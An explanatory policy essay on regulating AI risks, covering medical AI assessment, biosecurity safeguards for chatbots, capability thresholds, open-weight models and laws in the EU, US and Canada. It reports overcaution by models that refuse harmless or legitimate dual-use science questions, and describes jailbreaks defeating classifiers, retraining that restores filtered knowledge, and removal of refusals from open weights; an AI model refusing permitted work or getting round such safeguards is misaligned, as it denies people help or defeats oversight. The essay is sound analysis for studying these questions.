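Device makers reply that each sector's regulators know its hazards best. *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, from the trade association MedTech Europe, gives the example of AI that helps pathologists detect cancer. The maker must already prove that the software works in patients and monitor it after the sale, and the association argues that a second assessment for the AI would add no meaningful safety check. This argument is strong for ordinary errors, because a medical regulator knows that a missed melanoma is worse than an unnecessary follow-up, and a general AI inspector may not. It is weaker for adversarial examples, because the same technique can defeat a tumour detector and a traffic-sign reader, and a medical regulator may never have studied it.

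TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warns that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Both associations have money at stake, since device makers pay for these assessments and testing organisations sell them. A sensible compromise would be a single assessment by the sector's regulator, with help from specialists who work across sectors, that has to cover attacks on the AI. The EU's plan for machinery could lead to such an assessment if the Commission's new requirements are specific enough.

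### The cost of delaying safer products

Every extra test can delay a product, and people may die while they wait for a good one. Let $b$ be the number of deaths that a device would prevent each month and $d$ the months of delay that a test adds. Let $f$ be the chance that the test finds a serious flaw, and $h$ the number of deaths that the flaw would otherwise cause. If the company can repair whatever the test finds, the delay saves lives overall when

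$$f h > b d$$

If the test has a 10 percent chance of finding such a flaw, the break-even points are as follows.

| Deaths the device prevents each month | Delay | Deaths the flaw would have to cause to justify the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 months | 60 |
| 2 | 1 week | About 5 |
| 0.1 | 3 months | 3 |

Nobody has publicly documented a death from a scan that someone altered to fool an AI system. Holding back a very useful device for three months to test for this attack would therefore be hard to justify. A week is much easier to defend, and a company might not need even that, because it can attack its own model with images it already has, without recruiting patients, while the rest of the approval process goes on. A long delay does little harm if the device is no better than the radiologists who would otherwise read the scans.

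The same reasoning applies to self-driving cars. Waymo's figures imply that its cars have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers do. A rule that kept them off the road for 10 million miles would therefore lead to about 31 extra injury crashes, if average human drivers drove those miles instead. This is a good argument against suspending a whole service over an attack that has worked only in a laboratory. But the figures provide little evidence about freeway driving, which Waymo's comparison leaves out, and they can't justify the sale of a new company's car with no such record.

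Regulators can also reduce the harm from delay by attaching conditions to an approval. They could let hospitals use the imaging software only on signed scans, or only as a second reader after a radiologist has read the scan, until its maker finishes the adversarial tests. Patients would get most of the benefit in the meantime, as long as radiologists did read the scans first.

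## Rules and safeguards for dangerous information

A chatbot that explains how a disease spreads may be working exactly as its developer intended, and the danger lies in what a user decides to do with the answer. A nurse, a student or a novelist might ask the same question as someone planning an attack, and the correct answer would be the same for all of them. If chatbots needed approval as medical devices do, there would be no obvious fault to test for. When a car's brakes fail, by comparison, an engineer can look for the fault and a regulator can order a recall.

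Product law generally requires an injured person to show that a defect caused the injury. If someone else used a chatbot's answer to help commit a crime, a court has to decide how far the company is responsible for that person's choice, usually without knowing what they would have done without it. Lawmakers have mostly responded by regulating how companies manage risk, while letting them choose their own safeguards.

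### Safeguards from training data to DNA orders

#### Filtering the training data

A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data so the model never learns it. This matters most for models of genes and proteins. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, explain that such a model takes biological sequences as input instead of written requests, so it can't recognise a bad intention and refuse. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left out viruses known to infect humans. This filtering was only a partial barrier, because other researchers later restored a modest ability to analyse such viruses through further training.

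Filtering has also worked fairly well for text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that it removed much of a language model's knowledge about biological threats with little effect on its other abilities. The models still lacked this knowledge after 10,000 steps of retraining meant to restore it, although they could use dangerous information that someone gave them. Filtering also makes models less useful to scientists who work on the excluded subjects, since a model that has learned nothing about human viruses is of little use to a vaccine researcher.

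#### Refusals

Refusals stop people who ask directly and then give up. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) measured how often 52 models from ten developers refused. They wrote 398 questions that they think a model shouldn't answer for the general public and 144 that it should always answer, then asked every model each question ten times.

The models refused between 5.6 and 96.4 percent of the risky questions. Most answered more than 98 percent of the harmless ones, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused the largest share of risky questions, also refused 23.7 percent of the harmless ones. These mistaken refusals were concentrated in subjects close to the dangerous ones, so someone asking about ordinary cell biology would seldom be refused.

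That percentage understates how much refusals hinder scientists. Of the 398 risky questions, 149 concern dual-use research that Marshall and colleagues would let verified scientists ask about. Refusing these questions improves a model's score but also denies answers to virologists who need them for their work.

The researchers asked each question directly and didn't argue with the model after a refusal, so their results are a better guide to what a casual user would get than to what GAO's persistent investigators could obtain. They also counted any substantive answer as a failure, whether or not it was correct or useful.

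Four of the models went through the same test twice, a few weeks apart:

| Share of risky questions refused | May 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |

Three of the four changed by at least 12 points while keeping the same product name. A regulator or school relying on the May results would have been misinformed by July.

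#### Classifiers on questions and answers

A safety classifier is a filter outside the model that can block an answer the model would have given. Google seems to have added one to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the May and July tests. None of its refusals came from such a filter in May, but almost all did in July. Its results on harmless questions changed by no more than about two percentage points, so the extra protection had little effect on ordinary users.

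*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Anthropic's test of its own product, classifiers cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent. They also raised computing use by about 24 percent and refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. On a service with a million conversations a day, that would mean about 3,800 more refusals, nearly all to people with harmless aims. When Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration version, four people got through all eight levels.

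#### Account monitoring and restricted access

Some misuse becomes visible only over many conversations, each of which looks harmless alone. Companies look for patterns in an account's history and can slow down, suspend or report the user. Chan and colleagues note that logs help only if someone examines them. Monitoring also means a company keeps and sometimes reads private conversations. A suspended user may come back, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did with a second account. Companies publish counts of banned accounts, but these counts don't measure how many attacks the bans prevented.

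Restricted access lets a company give verified people answers that it withholds from everyone else. Marshall and colleagues propose three levels. Anyone could ask about general biology, verified scientists could also ask about dual-use methods, and only a few specially vetted biosecurity specialists could ask about the most dangerous subjects. Under this system, refusals would hinder a virologist at a large university much less, but a student, or a scientist at a small institute without the right paperwork, might wait weeks for access or never get it. Identity checks also do little to stop an insider with real credentials.

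#### Orders for synthetic DNA

Many biology projects need DNA that a specialised company makes to order. The company can check who the customer is and compare the order with a list of dangerous sequences. This check works regardless of which chatbot the customer used, if any, and it doesn't affect people who only read about biology. Legitimate customers may face extra paperwork and a delay while staff review an order that resembles a dangerous sequence.

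Most DNA screening checks sequences for similarity to known threats. Chan and colleagues describe a study in which researchers showed that existing tools didn't reliably detect AI-designed variants of dangerous proteins. The researchers disclosed the problem privately, and the revised tools detected far more of the variants. Chan and colleagues recommend checking what a sequence would do as well as what it resembles, and building the check into benchtop machines, which make DNA in the customer's laboratory.

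US policy on screening has been unsettled. A 2024 White House framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen their orders. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill in early 2026 to require screening. Without such a law, screening depends on funding conditions and on what suppliers choose to do, and those that screen carefully can lose business to competitors that don't.

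### Capability thresholds

Stronger safeguards annoy users and cost money, so developers try to reserve them for models that could do serious harm. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes the resulting policies as sets of if-then commitments. If tests show that a model has reached a defined level of ability, the company applies safeguards it specified in advance or doesn't release the model publicly.

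In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with what it calls AI Safety Level 3 protections, which include classifiers for weapons-related questions and tighter security against theft of the model. These protections are meant for models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 could do this, but it could no longer rule it out. Two months later, OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer, as "High" capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI also lacked definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

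Both companies therefore acted on uncertainty. The laboratory trial that summer found no clear benefit to novices, so the companies may have acted too early. That seems a reasonable mistake to risk, because a company can relax a filter later but can't withdraw information its model has already given someone.

Marshall and colleagues report that by mid-2026 Anthropic was applying equivalent protections to Claude Opus 4.8, and OpenAI still rated GPT-5.5 as High. Google put Gemini 3.1 Pro below its own critical level but took precautions. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic again treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that in November the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed the higher threshold, which covers help with novel chemical or biological weapons.

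The thresholds affect how often models refuse users' questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, refused 41.1 percent of the risky questions in BioTIER, less than half as many as Anthropic's strongest models did. This is consistent with the policy, since a less capable model gives less useful answers.

One weakness of the system is that each company writes its own thresholds, runs most of the tests and can rewrite the policy. Another is that testers can show that a model is dangerous more easily than they can show that it is safe. Zhang reports that even after extensive testing, Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. The company warned that it might soon be unable to rule out that a new model had reached the next threshold.

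### Models that anyone can download

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can add a filter after launch. Once it releases the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), people can copy the model, alter it and run it on their own computers. According to Chan and colleagues, the developer can then no longer enforce monitoring or output screening, or revoke access. Users can also remove the model's refusals through further training. Filtering the training data and screening DNA orders still help, because neither depends on control of the finished model.

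The open-weight models in BioTIER also started with weaker refusals. The best of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, refused 47.1 percent of the risky questions. The gap in ability between open-weight and closed models is small and has been shrinking. Zhang cites an estimate that open-weight models trail by six months to a year, but Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best one was about three months behind in early December.

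Releasing a model's weights lets outside researchers examine it, lets a hospital use it without sending patient records to another company, and prevents a few large firms from controlling who may use it. Many AI tools for biology are also open. An analysis cited by Chan and colleagues found 1,107 such tools in 76 countries. It assessed 57 leading ones in detail, and 61.5 percent of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. It found no relationship between how much a tool could help with misuse and how freely available it was, which suggests that developers seldom take that risk into account.

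Developers often defend a release by pointing to its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what people can already do. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it found that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below its closed model o3 on questions about practical biology problems. Other open-weight models did about as well. OpenAI concluded that the release could add to biological risk, but that the existence of similar models limited how much.

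This reasoning is sound for a single release but can mislead over a series. Suppose each new open-weight model raises a malicious user's chance of success by 5 percent compared with the best model already available. Every developer could truthfully call its own contribution small, yet after ten releases the chance would be about 63 percent higher than at the start. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as people with only web search, would show the total increase.

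### Laws on the most capable models

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Since August 2025, their developers have had to document how the models work and inform companies that build products on them. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ computing operations poses "systemic risk". Its developer must also test it, including by attacking it, reduce serious risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that don't comply up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation requirements unless they pose systemic risk.

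Two American states have passed laws aimed at catastrophes caused by AI. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and its main duties start in January 2027. Both laws require large AI developers to publish their safety policies and report certain incidents to the state.

| Law | Harm it covers | Deadline for reports |
|---|---|---|
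| AI Act, serious incidents | Includes one death, serious harm to someone's health, or serious damage to property | Without undue delay |
| SB 53 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | At least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | 72 hours |
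| RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | The same thresholds as SB 53 | 72 hours |

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by its cause as well as by the number of deaths. The risk must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades human control, or carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Conventional explosives and firearms aren't on the list. Neither of the plots in GAO's tests would qualify, even though one was meant to cause mass casualties. The law also excludes information available in much the same form without an AI model, so the definition reflects the marginal-risk argument.

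SB 53 applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Computing power is easy to measure, but a developer with better methods may build an equally capable model with less of it and fall outside the law. Zhang observes that governments have so far mostly required transparency about these risks and seldom prescribed particular safeguards. No state or EU rule sets a refusal rate, for example. A fixed rate would be hard to enforce, given how much refusal rates changed between May and July, but regulators could require companies to publish the results of repeated tests.

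### Lawsuits by US states

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, reinforced delusions and helped users plan violent attacks, including mass shootings, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). All the attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans. Florida had sued OpenAI in June.

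The states rely on consumer protection law, which mostly concerns whether a company deceived its customers. The Associated Press's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports their claim that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT had been adequately tested for safety. A state may be able to win under this law without proving that a particular answer caused a particular attack, which avoids much of the difficulty with product law. A victory therefore wouldn't show that ChatGPT had made anyone more dangerous.

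OpenAI says it has built protections for children, will keep improving them, and wants industry-wide policies. All the allegations in the lawsuits may date from before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found in October that some of that version's protections didn't work as intended. The courts haven't ruled on the claims, but suits like these can lead to product changes without a ruling. In August, for example, Meta agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram in an $18 billion settlement covering claims by nearly every state.

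### When a company should alert the police

OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account months before the attack but did not tell the police. Canadian politicians have since debated what the law should require. British Columbia's attorney general has asked for changes to the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

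The federal government's proposal, Bill C-34, is more cautious. If a user expressed an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, a chatbot would have to immediately interrupt the conversation and direct them to a crisis service where a human is available. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) notes that companies would have to publish their policies and statistics but would have no duty to report incidents. According to McCarthy Tétrault, a Canadian law firm, a company would also have to describe any procedure it has for alerting the police to a risk of death or serious injury, and disclose how often it does so. A company with no such procedure could apparently comply by saying so. Penalties could reach C$10 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

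A stricter law could copy the rule for therapists in many US states, who must act when a patient makes a serious threat against an identifiable person. Chatbot companies would find this rule harder to follow. A therapist knows the patient and sees only a few dozen people, while a company would have to search the messages of millions of strangers and tell real threats from crime fiction.

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning serious violence. If software flagged 90 percent of those 100 and 0.1 percent of everyone else, it would flag 90 dangerous people and about 100,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one alert in 1,000 would be correct. If trained staff then dismissed 99 percent of the false alarms and kept 80 percent of the true ones, the police would receive about 1,072 reports, of which 72, or one in 15, would be about someone dangerous. A law requiring companies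 to report every flagged conversation would therefore make the real threats hard to find among the false alarms. It might be workable to require that people review the flagged conversations and report specific, credible threats.

Even the disclosure rule in C-34 has critics. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an article on the website of a Canadian advocacy group, predicts that the rule will encourage companies to give police sensitive chats that they would otherwise need a judge's permission to see. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the government's review of the bill against the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, lists protection from unreasonable searches among the rights the bill engages. Publishing the number of police notifications would also help the critics, because they could see a sudden rise.

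The bill isn't law yet. On 5 December 2026, a parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left and planned to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

### Hearings in the US Senate

Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested GAO's investigation, will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January 2027. Mascaro reports that one of her first hearings will cover AI risks and ways to improve safety. Hassan says that unless Congress acts, a major attack planned with AI is "a question of when — not if". GAO's tests can't support that much certainty, because nobody tried to carry out the plans.

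Senators could use the hearings to ask companies for the missing records on suspended accounts and police referrals. A more modest bill, which the House of Representatives passed in November 2025, would require the Department of Homeland Security to assess terrorist groups' use of generative AI every year. When MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported on the bill, it was waiting in the committee that Hassan will lead. If the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

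### How strict the limits should be

People who want stricter limits argue that voluntary safeguards leave gaps. Marshall and colleagues found that the least restrictive model alone answered 95 percent of the risky questions, so one company's caution does little if a competitor's model will answer. They call for a shared minimum standard. Supporters of binding rules add that an outbreak could kill far more people than a shooting, that nobody can recall a model's weights once they are released, and that companies under commercial pressure may relax safeguards that no law requires.

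Opponents reply that the measured benefit to attackers is small or uncertain, that much of the information is public, and that filters mostly block people who mean no harm. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association fears that companies will suppress lawful expression to avoid fines under C-34, according to Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says*. Scientists could lose help with vaccines and treatments, and those losses would be hard to see because nobody records the experiments that researchers abandon after an AI refuses to help.

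The two sides come closest to agreeing on the most dangerous biology. It makes up a tiny fraction of the field, few people need it, and the possible harm is enormous, so even a small added risk can justify withholding it from the general public. The change to Gemini suggests that a company can refuse many more risky questions with almost no effect on harmless ones. But many of the additional refusals may have concerned dual-use methods, where refusals do hinder research. A minimum standard would be easier to defend if it covered only the narrowest category and gave scientists quick access to the rest.

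The marginal-risk objection is stronger against limits on information about ordinary weapons, because that information is easier to find and police, hunters and novelists all have reasons to discuss it. In conversations about shootings or knife attacks, a user's stated wish to hurt someone is usually a better reason to intervene than the facts they ask for. Interrupting such a conversation withholds little information from the public, but the company has to judge the user's intentions correctly, and a mistake is much more serious for the user if the company must report the conversation to the police.
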